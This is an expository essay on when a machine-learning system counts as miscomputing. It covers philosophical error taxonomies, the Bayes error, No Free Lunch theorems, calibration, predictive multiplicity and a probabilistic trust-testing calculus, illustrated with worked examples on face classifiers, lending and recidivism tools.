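# Data-driven miscomputation: when does a machine-learning system perform as intended?

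## What is a miscomputation, and why are learned systems a hard case?

A miscomputation is a computing system's failure to compute what it is supposed to compute. Philosophers of computer science developed the idea with conventional software in mind, where people state in advance what a program must do and can later check the program against that statement. The idea is hard to apply to machine-learning systems because their behaviour comes from fitting a model to examples, and nobody specifies beforehand which output each input should get. Even a good model gives some wrong outputs, and its designers know this when they release it, so a wrong output does not settle whether the system has failed. It is not obvious what would.

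Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, try to extend the older theory of miscomputation to learned systems. Most of their account depends on that theory, which is easiest to explain with a small program.

### A program and its levels

The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) uses a short program that computes factorials. If the input is 0, the program returns 1. Otherwise it multiplies the input by the result of running itself on the input minus one. If a plus sign is mistakenly written in place of the multiplication sign, the program still runs, but given 4 it returns 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11 instead of 24.

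The computer has carried out every instruction in the code. The answer 11 is wrong because it doesn't meet the specification, "obtain the factorial of an integer", which is separate from the code. A specification states what a system must do, before anyone builds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* attributes to Turner the view that a specification gives the conditions under which a program is correct. Petricek's *Miscomputation in Software Development. Learning to Live with Errors* likewise holds that we can't speak of malfunction without a specification separate from the code.

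Several layers of description, called levels of abstraction, lie between that sentence and the electrical charges in the machine. The first two columns below roughly follow Floridi and colleagues' layers for the factorial program, and the third gives an error that could arise at each layer.

| Level | In the factorial program | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Obtain the factorial of an integer | The request is ill-defined, so nothing could satisfy it |
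| Function definition | Integers in, integers out | The function takes real numbers |
| Algorithm design | Return 1 for 0; otherwise multiply the input by the result for the input minus one | The rule adds where it should multiply |
| Programming | A handful of commands in the language C | A bracket is missing |
| Physical implementation | Hardware with enough memory | The processor overheats |

The intention of whoever wanted the program sits above the specification. Each level implements the one above it and is judged by it, so people judge the algorithm by the intention and the code by the algorithm. The code denotes machine-code operations, which have a correct form but no meaning of their own, and these operations control the physical charges. As Buda and colleagues summarise the theory, a system is correct only if every level matches the one above it. The system must do everything in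 the specification and nothing else, with the intended efficiency. It must also follow the algorithm and run without errors on its hardware.

Large software systems, however, rarely have a full specification, as Petricek points out. In a dialogue by Petricek (2017), a pupil objects that mathematical proof of correctness may suit the factorial function but not a real system, whose builders start without a complete statement of what they want. The contrast between conventional programs and learned models is therefore less sharp, because both can lack a full specification. Any difference between them has to lie in how the missing parts are filled in.

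### Sorting the errors

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. Buda and colleagues interpret these as failures in the physical execution of a program and failures in its design, respectively. A faulty memory chip would cause an error of functioning. On their reading, the misplaced plus sign would cause an error of conclusion.

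In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) refined this into a taxonomy of four kinds of error, tied to the levels. The factorial program can illustrate each kind.

- A mistake is a conceptual error, in which one person misunderstands what another wanted. A client asks for the factorial and the designer takes this to mean the sum of the numbers up to the input.
- A failure is a material error: someone formulates the requirements badly or turns them into a poor algorithm. A designer who forgets to say what happens at 0 produces a program that goes on calling itself.
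- A slip is an error of syntax or meaning in the code, such as the missing bracket. Programming tools usually catch slips before the program runs, which is why Buda and colleagues find them the least interesting of the four.
- An operational malfunction is a hardware fault while the program is running. A cooling fan stops and the processor overheats.

The plus sign is hard to classify. If the programmer hit the wrong key, it looks like a slip, yet the line is still valid C and a compiler would accept it. If the programmer misread the algorithm, the same character is a mistake. Classifying an error therefore requires some knowledge of how it came about, which the code alone does not show.

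### Can a copy of a program malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues conclude from the theory that an individual copy of a program cannot malfunction. They start from ordinary artefacts, which can malfunction in two ways. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one may justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor that has lost a few teeth and sometimes fails to start the engine. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has an undesirable side effect that it need not have, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the user's hand.

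Both judgments about an individual artefact require comparing it with normal specimens. The worn starter motor is defective because other motors of the same type start the car more often. Copies of a program don't differ in this way. Every copy of the plus-sign program returns 11 for 4, and no copy is less reliable than another unless the hardware differs. Floridi and colleagues discuss a program that adds two numbers although its author meant it to multiply them. They hold that a copy should be judged against addition, which it performs correctly, so the fault lies in the design. If a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) introduces the error, the fault belongs to the compiler, which is also software, so the same reasoning applies to it.

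Floridi and colleagues treat side effects the same way. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as a file that Windows needs to start, and several thousand computers would no longer boot. They attribute the problem to the update's designers rather than to a misfunction, even though it looks like one, because every copy had the defect and there were no normal copies to compare it with.

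Floridi and colleagues allow one loose exception, which is that a whole type of software can misfunction in comparison with another type that does the same work. For example, a word processor that restarted whenever a user switched between a left-to-right and a right-to-left script would misfunction in comparison with a rival that did not. If no rival existed, one could compare the program with a possible program that meets the same general requirements without the side effect. Even then, they doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, since it always reduces to an error of design or specification.

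Whether a copy of the plus-sign program is wrong depends on the standard one picks, since each copy follows its own code faultlessly but does not meet the client's request. Floridi and colleagues judge the copy by its code and the design by the specification, so they always place the fault with a designer or the hardware. Buda and colleagues report a later objection that this puts too much responsibility on software engineers, who neither control nor build everything their programs rely on. In the *EVE Online* case, the objectors point to the engineers of Windows, which did not block the harmful request to delete a file. Buda and colleagues are not satisfied with that either, because it only moves the blame from one group of engineers to another.

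### Tucker, Dewhurst and the word itself

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, defines miscomputation as computing in a way that violates a norm about what the system should be computing. A calculator with a dead battery does not miscompute, because it computes nothing. Explaining miscomputation therefore requires identifying what the system is computing, what it should be computing, and how the two can differ.

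According to Tucker, a system's internal structure determines what it computes, while what it should compute depends on something outside the system, which may be a designer's intention, an evolutionary history, or its role in a larger system. Suppose a designer wants a device that responds differently to three voltage ranges but mistakenly builds one that responds to only two. The device still computes a definite function, but not the one the designer intended.

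In a footnote, Tucker adds that if two people intend different functions for the same device, it may miscompute relative to one intention and not the other. He sets this complication aside for simplicity. That is reasonable for a calculator, but the complication is hard to avoid with a learned system, whose intended function may depend on a designer, a body of data and many users. He also assumes that a given input always yields the same output, but many image generators can produce different pictures from the same prompt.

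Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, denies that miscomputation exists. On the mechanistic view he defends, a machine computes by transforming inputs according to a rule, and its physical structure determines that rule. An AND gate, for example, gives a high output only when both its inputs are high. If its sensitivity drifts until one high input is enough, it behaves as an OR gate. Dewhurst says that the gate then computes OR correctly, although most people would say that it miscomputes AND. The component has changed, and the change may well be a malfunction, but on his view the computing has not gone wrong. Other hardware faults stop the machine from computing altogether. He attributes errors of design, manufacture, programming and use to the people who make them. He therefore recognises hardware problems and design errors, including programming errors, but no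 separate category of miscomputation.

One could object that the gate was meant to compute AND, so its new behaviour is a miscomputation. Dewhurst answers that the machine has no access to what its designer meant and cannot be at fault for following the rule it has. He concedes that a machine that misrepresents its surroundings because of a fault might count as miscomputing if computing always involves representing something, though he rejects that view. The concession matters for classifiers because people normally read their outputs as claims about the world, such as "this is a wolf".

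Even if Dewhurst is right, nearly all of the question remains, by his own account. He does not want to ban the word "miscomputation", and he accepts that people usually use it to mean a mismatch between what a machine does and what it should do, which is how Tucker defines it. He and Tucker disagree mainly about whether to call the mismatch computational. One would still want to know whether a system does what somebody wanted and, if not, what caused the mismatch. Dewhurst insists on identifying the cause, because a programming error needs a different repair from a manufacturing defect.

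Learned systems are somewhat hard to fit into Dewhurst's classification, though. A model can mislabel a photograph even when its hardware works and its training code has no bugs. Dewhurst could count this as a design error, since the designers chose the training examples, and he does quote the saying "garbage in, garbage out". But to call the examples garbage, someone must first say what good ones would have been.

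### From coding to curing

In conventional programming, people write the rules the program follows, whereas in machine learning much of their effort goes into preparing data. Buda and colleagues describe this as a shift from coding to "curing", which they take from Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe's *From Coding to Curing*. Curing covers cleaning, combining and resampling data before training. Angius and Plebe use autonomous vehicles as their case and argue that a trained deep-learning model's behaviour depends much more on how people curate the dataset than on the model's algorithms.

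Buda and colleagues conclude that a learned model has no functional specification of its own. Someone decided what function the factorial program should compute and then wrote the code, whereas a learned model's function is a result of training. They compare training to an automatic version of requirements elicitation, the stage at which software engineers interview clients to find out what a program should do.

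The designer of a face classifier has a purpose in mind. Buda and colleagues, for example, describe the intended function of such a system as sorting faces by gender traits. But this purpose does not specify the correct output for a given photograph. Tucker's theory requires that we can state a computing system's norm in terms of its own inputs and outputs, for instance "when the input is above five volts, output more than five volts". A designer can do this for the factorial function in two lines. A face classifier's inputs are grids of pixels, and no one can write a list or rule that gives the correct output for each grid; if anyone could, there would be little reason to train a model.

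Petricek's point about incomplete specifications also needs an answer for learned systems. When a conventional specification has a gap, a programmer decides what the program should do and writes it down, and a colleague can ask why. But if a classifier's purpose leaves a case open, the examples and the training procedure determine how the classifier handles it, often without anyone noticing the gap.

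For this reason Buda and colleagues assess the whole ML system rather than the model alone. The system has three parts. The training sample is the set of inputs from which the model learns. The training engine is a conventional program that adjusts the model to the sample. It has a functional specification and can fail in the same ways as other conventional programs. The learned model is the program that results from running the engine on the sample, and it has no functional specification. The examples that developers later use to test the model, and the predictions it makes, are data outside the system.

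### One classifier, and a question

A simplified version of the face classifier shows the limits of what a training sample can represent. The system receives a photograph and returns "male" or "female". In this example, it will be used on 50 men and 50 women. Ten of these 100 people have features more typical of the other group, but the developers collected only typical faces for the training sample. The numbers are invented, but the gap in the sample follows an example from Buda and colleagues.

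| Group | In the population | In the training sample | Label the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with masculine features | 45 | 50 | male |
| Men with feminine features | 5 | 0 | female |
| Women with feminine features | 45 | 50 | female |
| Women with masculine features | 5 | 0 | male |

The ground truth for a photograph is the answer that people take to be true of the person in it. Developers usually know it from a label someone has attached. A distribution records how often each possible value occurs in a group. Here the ground truth has a distribution of 50 men to 50 women. A sample is the part of the population that someone has collected, and its distribution may differ from that of the whole population. In the table, the sample leaves out a group that one person in ten belongs to. The model has learned a rule based on the features, which fits all 100 training examples.

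The output distribution is how often the system gives each of its possible outputs. Over this population the model outputs "male" 50 times and "female" 50 times, the same totals as the ground truth, but ten of the answers are wrong. Comparing overall totals would miss all ten errors, while comparing within each row would reveal them, since the model is wrong about all five men with feminine features. Anyone comparing distributions must therefore also choose which ones to compare.

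Buda and colleagues ask, "what does it mean for an ML system to satisfactorily approximate the intended performance?" One answer, they write, is to check whether the output distribution stays within a threshold distance of a reference distribution, which the outputs are supposed to match. They then ask which reference to use, and their discussion of the face classifier shows why the choice matters.

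If the model labels one of the men with feminine features "female", it follows the training sample, where such features always went with that label, but the answer doesn't match the ground truth. Buda and colleagues say this can count as a miscomputation because the sample differs from the real world. If the model labels him "male", the answer is true but departs from the pattern in the sample. They say this can also count as a miscomputation, with the sample as the reference.

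Buda and colleagues name two further candidates. Where the designer does not want the system to reproduce the world as it is, the reference may be an ideal distribution that the designer has in mind, and questions of trust and fairness then replace questions of correctness. The other candidate concerns systems such as text-to-image generators. A generator may return two different pictures for one prompt, and there is no single true answer for either to match. For such systems, they would also consider how closely the pictures fit the prompt as an expression of what the user wanted, so the standard would include users' purposes.

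## Is every wrong output a miscomputation?

Developers of machine-learning systems routinely publish how often their systems are wrong. In *Loss*, a history of the idea of error, Campolo (2025) quotes a well-known image-classification paper that reports a "top-1" error rate of 37.5% and a "top-5" error rate of 17.0%. The model's top-ranked label was wrong for more than a third of the test images, and the right label was missing from its top five for about one image in six. The paper presents these figures as a considerable improvement on earlier systems.

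Errors also have a use in training. As Campolo explains, a loss function measures the difference between a model's output and the desired output, and the training procedure uses this difference to adjust the model. A learned model can make errors without any component malfunctioning. The mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on error from the late 1940s, by contrast studied how a network could stay accurate enough when its components malfunction at random.

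Buda and colleagues nonetheless list wrong predictions among the miscomputations of an ML system. This is consistent with their question about satisfactory approximation only if a wrong output is distinct from a failure of the system.

### Design, prediction and justification

Buda and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in ML systems. Design errors arise in the training engine or the training sample. As in the older distinction between mistakes and failures, an inconsistent choice is a mistake and an incomplete one is a failure. In the engine, developers choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. One of the paper's examples of a mistake is pairing a loss function that requires probabilities between 0 and 1 with an output layer that can produce any number from 0 upwards. For an output of 2, the formula can include the logarithm of −1, which is undefined. Leaving out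 the batch size, the number of examples the engine processes at a time, would be a failure, and the software may then use an unsuitable default or crash. Training samples can also be inconsistent or incomplete, like the face classifier's sample with no untypical faces.

A prediction error is a mismatch between the output and the ground truth. In a widely cited experiment that Buda and colleagues describe, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a model that otherwise performed well labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Ordinary photographs with unusual textures or lighting can cause similar errors.

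A justification error is a correct output produced for a bad reason. Buda and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs. Many of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Using LIME, a technique for finding which parts of an input influenced a prediction, researchers found that the classifier relied on the background. When it labels a wolf in snow "wolf", the label is correct, but Buda and colleagues still count an error because the label is based on the background, so on their account a system can miscompute without giving a wrong output.

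These categories overlap. The same classifier would probably label a dog in snow "wolf". That is a prediction error, but it results from a design error, because the sample has too few dogs in snow. Buda and colleagues point out a similar overlap in language systems, which often train on numerical representations of words produced by an earlier model. A bad representation is a prediction error of the earlier model and a design error of the later system.

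The wolf classifier's developers could remove the cause of its errors, but other prediction errors would remain even if the sample and the engine had no defects.

### The Bayes error

Buda and colleagues explain prediction errors with the formula Y = F(X) + ε, where X is what the system receives, Y is the true answer, F(X) is the part of the answer that depends on X, and ε (epsilon) is the effect of everything the system cannot observe. Training only approximates F because it uses a limited number of examples. Even a model that had learned F exactly would still make errors because of ε.

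Suppose a lender receives applications from people with identical records, 70% of whom will repay. If repaying is coded as 1 and defaulting as 0, F(X) is 0.7 for everyone, and ε is +0.3 for a person who repays and −0.7 for one who defaults. The lender can't tell from the record which applies. The best available rule is to predict "repays" for everyone, and it is wrong about 30% of them.

The same reasoning gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor could reach with the given inputs. For each input, the best rule gives the more common answer, so it is wrong as often as the less common answer occurs. The Bayes error is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each input is. If half the applicants had a stronger record and 90% of that half repaid, the rule would be wrong for 10% of them and 30% of the other half, so the Bayes error would be 20%. *Practical estimation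 of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes the Bayes error as the average uncertainty of the labels.

Buda and colleagues call ε the Bayes error, but ε is defined for a single applicant and the Bayes error is a rate over all of them. They also treat ε as independent of the input, which suits a measurement such as weight better than a yes-or-no answer. For applicants with the stronger record, ε is +0.1 or −0.9, so its possible values depend on the record. Their main point still holds after both corrections, because no model can use information that its inputs do not contain.

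The Bayes error is fixed only for a given set of inputs. If the lender also asked which applicants were about to lose their jobs, it could probably separate some of the defaulters from the rest, and the Bayes error would fall. A lender could therefore reach the lowest possible error rate for its inputs and still be open to criticism for collecting too little information.

Developers also rarely know what the Bayes error is. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* describes a case where an existing method estimated it to be higher than the test error of a real image classifier. No classifier can do better than the Bayes error in the long run, so the estimate was presumably too high. A developer who blames wrong outputs on unavoidable noise needs better evidence than an estimate like this.

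If every prediction error is a miscomputation, even the best possible model miscomputes for 30% of applicants, and the word no longer separates systems that fail from systems that work. Tucker's definition is more useful here because it refers to a norm. No system could meet the norm "give the true answer for every applicant" with these records, but the lender's rule always meets the norm "give the likelier answer", even for applicants who go on to default.

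### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Buda and colleagues give another argument that prediction errors are inevitable. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all classification algorithms perform equally well on new inputs, on average across all possible datasets. They infer that a model that does well on some data points must do worse on others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The rule "always guess tasty" makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so on average it is wrong half the time. The same counts hold for each of the 128 possible rules, including those that bet against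 past experience.

The average covers all the histories, but a person lives through only one of them. Each rule has a history in which it makes no errors, so the theorem does not imply that a model must err on the problem it faces. For example, a model that learns to tell even numbers from odd ones by their last digit can be right every time. Buda and colleagues infer a conclusion about performance across the data points of one problem from a result about performance across different problems, and the theorem does not support that inference.

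They also cite a paper by David Wolpert and William Macready on optimisation, the search for inputs that give the best value of some function, although Wolpert proved separate theorems for learning from examples. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that the optimisation theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems only if reshuffling the values of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. They consider this unlikely for the kinds of problem people want to solve.

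In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool for comparing algorithms, but he denies that the theorems imply we should treat problems that way. An algorithm's performance in practice depends on how well it suits the problems it is used on, and he argues that nobody can formally justify preferring one algorithm to another without assuming something about those problems. This applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that did best on data held back from training, because without such an assumption, choosing the one that did worst is equally defensible.

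Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every possible history the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the past then carries no information about the future. They add that many standard algorithms take a set of candidate rules as input along with the data, and that one can justify such an algorithm relative to those candidates. They agree with Wolpert that a procedure working from data alone must favour some patterns over others. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a related result, that for any learner there is some task on which it does badly. If a developer chose a learner that does badly on the task at hand, that would be a design error, and a different learner might do better. The Bayes error is much better evidence that some errors are unavoidable, because it concerns a particular problem.

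### The right share and the right people

The loan example is also a problem for judging a system by its distance from a reference distribution. If the true outcomes are the reference, the distance can be measured as the gap between the share of applicants labelled "repays" and the 70% who do repay. The lender who predicts "repays" for everyone is then at a distance of 0.30.

A second lender labels applicants at random, 70% of them "repays" and 30% "defaults". This output distribution matches the true one, so the distance between the two is 0. But the lender labels 70% of the defaulters "repays" (21% of all applicants) and 30% of the repayers "defaults" (another 21%), so it is wrong about 42% of applicants. If a lender labels a share q of applicants "repays" at random, the error rate is 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q).

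| Share labelled "repays" | Wrong labels | Distance from the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 42% | 0 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.30 |

The error rate falls from the third row to the fourth, but the distance grows. With a threshold of 0.10, the test would accept the lender who guesses and reject the one who makes the fewest possible errors.

The errors get worse if the records differ and a lender reads them the wrong way round. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants would repay, and the lender approves exactly the 50 who would not. Every decision is wrong, even though the share of approvals is right. If 70 would repay and the lender approves 70, at most 60 decisions can be wrong, because there are only 30 defaulters to approve. The lender reaches that limit by approving all 30 defaulters and 40 repayers, and rejecting the other 30 repayers. The distance is 0 in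 both cases.

Correctness of single outputs and correctness of the distribution are therefore different standards, though they are related. Each wrong label changes the total by at most one applicant, so the predicted share can't differ from the true share by more than the error rate. A system with no wrong outputs must match the distribution, but a system can match the distribution and still mislabel applicants. Which standard matters more depends on what the lender wants to do. It needs an accurate share to set aside money for bad loans, but deciding whom to lend to requires accurate labels for individual applicants.

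A system in use shows a similar pattern. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) study RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will reoffend. In their test data, on people released in 2019, 29% returned to prison under a new sentence, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 71% of the time. RisCanvi was right 71.5% of the time and missed 84.3% of those who reoffended. Their figures imply that it flagged only about 8% of people. Singh and Castillo also propose a method that gives each person the lowest risk score that any of 78 models assigns. It was right 71.2% of the time but flagged about 40% of people. The two methods are wrong almost equally often, but RisCanvi flags far fewer people than reoffend, while the proposed method flags more.

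### Calibration

A lender could avoid part of the difficulty by giving each applicant a probability of repaying instead of predicting "repays" or "defaults". The usual standard for such outputs is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability p it gives, a share p of the cases given that probability turn out true. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of patients with a predicted 10% risk of heart disease, exactly 10% of whom should have it. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) gives an example of a bad predictor, a weather forecaster who announced a 90% chance of rain on 100 days, only 50 of which were rainy.

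Calibration is stricter than matching the overall share, because it compares predictions with outcomes separately for each stated probability. It is less strict than requiring each output to be correct. A lender who gives every applicant with the same record a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated if the predicted outcome occurs for 70% of them, and no single default proves the lender wrong.

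The yes-or-no lenders all fail this standard if we read "repays" as probability 1 and "defaults" as probability 0. A common measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated probability and the share that turns out true. It is 0.30 for the lender who always predicts "repays", 0.42 for the one who guesses, and 1 for the one who gets all 100 applicants wrong. When the only outputs are 0 and 1, this measure equals the error rate. Measuring calibration therefore detects the lender who gets every applicant wrong, which checking the overall share did not.

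A calibrated predictor can still be nearly useless. Qiao notes that you can divide the inputs into groups in any way, give each member its group's actual rate, and get a perfectly calibrated predictor. Suppose a lender can use applicants' records to divide them into two equal groups, and 90% of the first group repay but only 50% of the second. Giving everyone 0.7 is calibrated, and so is giving 0.9 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, but only the predictor that separates the groups helps the lender choose between applicants. Błasiok and colleagues give an extreme example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that gives both a probability of ½ is perfectly calibrated, even though the input fully determines the label.

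The same example shows a defect in the expected calibration error. If the predictor gives the first input slightly less than ½ and the second slightly more, it has improved a little, yet the measure jumps from 0 to almost ½. In practice people group similar probabilities into bins, but here the result then depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Błasiok and colleagues propose instead measuring the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in the predictions needed to make the predictor perfectly calibrated. In this example that distance is tiny. Qiao proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case, though one can approximate it.

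Even with a well-calibrated predictor, the lender must eventually approve or refuse each application, including one from someone with a probability of 0.7. Some of these decisions will be wrong about the individual.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can also have the same error rate but be wrong about different people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. It is closely related to the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

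Their smallest example has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The right answer is "positive" when exactly one feature is present, and each of the four combinations of features occurs 25 times. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, can get at most three of the combinations right. Any of the four can be the one it gets wrong, so there are four equally good classifiers, each with 75% accuracy. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and every case gets a wrong answer from one of the four. The Bayes error here is zero because the features determine the answer, so the errors come from the decision to use a linear classifier.

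Marx and colleagues then searched for such models in eight datasets on crime and pretrial release in the United States. One dataset, on rearrest, came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of a risk tool called COMPAS. The best linear model for this dataset had an error rate of about 33%, and a model only one percentage point less accurate changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model was chosen from all those within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy. This share ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets.

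When two models give different yes-or-no answers about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people on whom they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. More accurate models therefore have less room to disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models whose performance was statistically indistinguishable gave conflicting predictions for the same patients. Higher-capacity models, which can fit more complex patterns, were more accurate and disagreed less, which is consistent with this limit.

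Singh and Castillo found a milder problem in Catalonia. Two models picked at random from their 78 gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. The models mostly disagreed about people close to the cut-off between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo suggest that the models agree partly because each had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation.

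The two studies' results are closer than they appear from the headline figures. Marx and colleagues' 17% is the largest disagreement they could find with the best model, while Singh and Castillo's 91% is an average over pairs. The closer counterpart to Marx and colleagues' 44% is the roughly 30% of people in Catalonia on whom at least one of the 78 models differed from the others. Examining more models could raise that share but not lower it. Marx and colleagues found 10% instead of 44% when they used a simpler method that examined fewer models.

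Well-calibrated models can disagree too. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) examined models that output probabilities in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and found conflicting predictions even among models with nearly the best attainable calibration error.

When two equally accurate models disagree about someone, one of them has made a prediction error, but neither is the worse system. Replacing the model that erred with the other would correct that error but introduce errors about other people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that when such models strongly conflict about a person, they are arguably incapable of a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall. This is a plausible reason to add a check on individuals to any test of the whole distribution, though agreement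 among models doesn't prove they are right, since they may all make the same error.

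## How is closeness to a reference distribution tested?

To test whether a system's outputs are close enough to a reference distribution, a tester has to run the system many times, count the outputs and compare the counts with those expected under the reference. Buda and colleagues cite a logical system called TPTND that turns this procedure into formal proofs. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero designed it for programs whose inner workings may be hidden, so a tester needs only the outputs (*Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, 2022).

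TPTND stands for Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction. Natural deduction is a style of formal proof in which each logical operation has rules for introducing it into a proof and for eliminating it. "Typed" means that every process carries a label for its output, such as "heads". Unusually, TPTND treats trust as an operation with its own rules, alongside "and", "or" and "if".

### Probabilities, expectations and frequencies

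TPTND has three main forms of statement, which D'Asaro and colleagues call judgements. Their coin examples illustrate all three.

| Judgement | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical probability | x : αₐ | The coin has a probability of 0.35 of landing heads |
| Expected probability | tₙ : αₐ, with a tilde over the a | In 100 tosses, heads should come up 35% of the time |
| Observed frequency | tₙ : α_f | In 100 tosses, heads came up 30 times |

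Here α is an output, t is a process and n is the number of times someone has run the process. The first two numbers are always equal, but the first describes an assumed distribution and the second applies that distribution to a specific number of runs. Only the third is obtained by running the process.

Each judgement follows from a context, a list of assumptions written to the left of the symbol ⊢. The tester states the reference distribution in the context. For a fair coin, the context assigns 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and for a fair die it assigns 1/6 to each face. The rules for building a context require the probabilities of one variable's outputs to add up to at most 1. *A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (2023), which develops a related system, notes that the description of the distribution may be incomplete, so a tester can state a probability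 for one output and leave the others open.

Two further rules produce the frequencies. The sampling rule takes a series of single runs and records the share of runs that gave a certain output. The update rule pools two series, weighting each by its length. For example, if a die shows a 1 in two of the first four throws and in one of the next four, the pooled frequency is 3/8.

### How a process passes or fails

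The rule that introduces Trust has three premises. One gives the reference probability a of an output. Another gives the frequency f of that output in n runs of the process under test. The last is that the gap between them is small enough:

|a − f| ≤ ε(n)

The threshold ε(n) depends on the number of runs, and D'Asaro and colleagues leave its size to be chosen for each application. In their examples, they mostly set it with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of probabilities that the data do not rule out. If all three premises hold, the tester may write Trust in front of the observed frequency. If the gap exceeds the threshold, a second rule introduces UTrust, meaning that the process is untrustworthy with respect to this reference.

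The coin that landed heads 30 times in 100 tosses can be tested first against a fair coin as the reference. The frequency of heads varies between batches of n tosses, with a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the reference probability of heads. For a fair coin and 100 tosses, this is 0.05. The observed frequency is 0.20 below the reference, or four standard deviations. A fair coin would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 batches, so this coin fails the test.

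Now suppose we test the same tosses against a reference of 0.35. The observed frequency is 0.05 away from the reference, which is about one standard deviation (0.048). A coin with probability 0.35 would produce a gap at least this large in about a third of batches, so the tested coin passes.

D'Asaro and colleagues' more realistic example works the same way. A company buys closed-source software that shortlists CVs, and wants to know whether the share of women on the shortlist reflects the Italian population. A shortlist with three women out of ten would pass, but it would fail if the population of interest were 70% female.

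### What a pass means

A pass shows only that the data are consistent with the reference distribution, not that the process follows it, because the same data usually pass against many references. For example, if a coin lands heads in 30 of 100 tosses, the 95% interval for its probability of heads runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. References of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 would all pass, but at most one of them can be the coin's real probability.

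The test also checks only the frequency. A device that gave 30 heads in a row and then 70 tails would pass against 0.35 too, even though it clearly doesn't behave like a tossed coin. The calculation with standard deviations assumes that the runs are independent, so a tester who doubts this needs a different test.

The rule that eliminates Trust lets a tester use a pass in later reasoning. From the verdict that a process is trustworthy, it derives a context in which the output's probability lies between a − ε(n) and a + ε(n). With a reference of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.09, the coin's probability of heads would lie between 0.26 and 0.44. This interval is centred on the reference rather than on the observed frequency of 0.30, so it includes 0.44, which is almost three standard deviations above the observed frequency, and excludes 0.22, which is compatible with the data. The interval is therefore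 better read as the range the tester has agreed to tolerate than as an estimate of the coin's probability. The matching rule for UTrust gives all the probabilities outside the interval.

TPTND also has rules for weighing rival reference distributions. D'Asaro and colleagues imagine five coins, two of them fair, one with a 0.8 probability of heads and two with a 0.9 probability. Someone draws a coin blindly, tosses it three times and gets two heads. At the 95% level, this result would pass the test against all three kinds of coin. Bayesian updating, which combines the probability of each hypothesis before the tosses with how well it predicts them, raises the probability that the coin is fair from 0.40 to about 0.46. This is more informative than three passes, but it requires knowing the mix of coins. Few people who test a learned model have a comparable list of all the distributions it might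 follow.

### When the context is unknown

A tester usually doesn't know the real probabilities of the system under test. TPTND represents this with an unknown context, which assigns every output the whole interval from 0 to 1. Nothing can be derived from such a context with the ordinary rules, but the Trust rules can be applied to it. They require a stated distribution for the premise about the reference but allow an unknown one for the premise about the observed frequency, so the calculus can be used on opaque systems.

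A rule called contraction can also turn an unknown context into a known one by replacing a range of possible probabilities with a single value. The tester may choose any function to pick the value, such as maximum likelihood, which picks the one that makes the observed data most probable. For example, if a die of unknown fairness shows a 6 in four of ten throws, contraction by maximum likelihood sets the probability of a 6 to 0.4.

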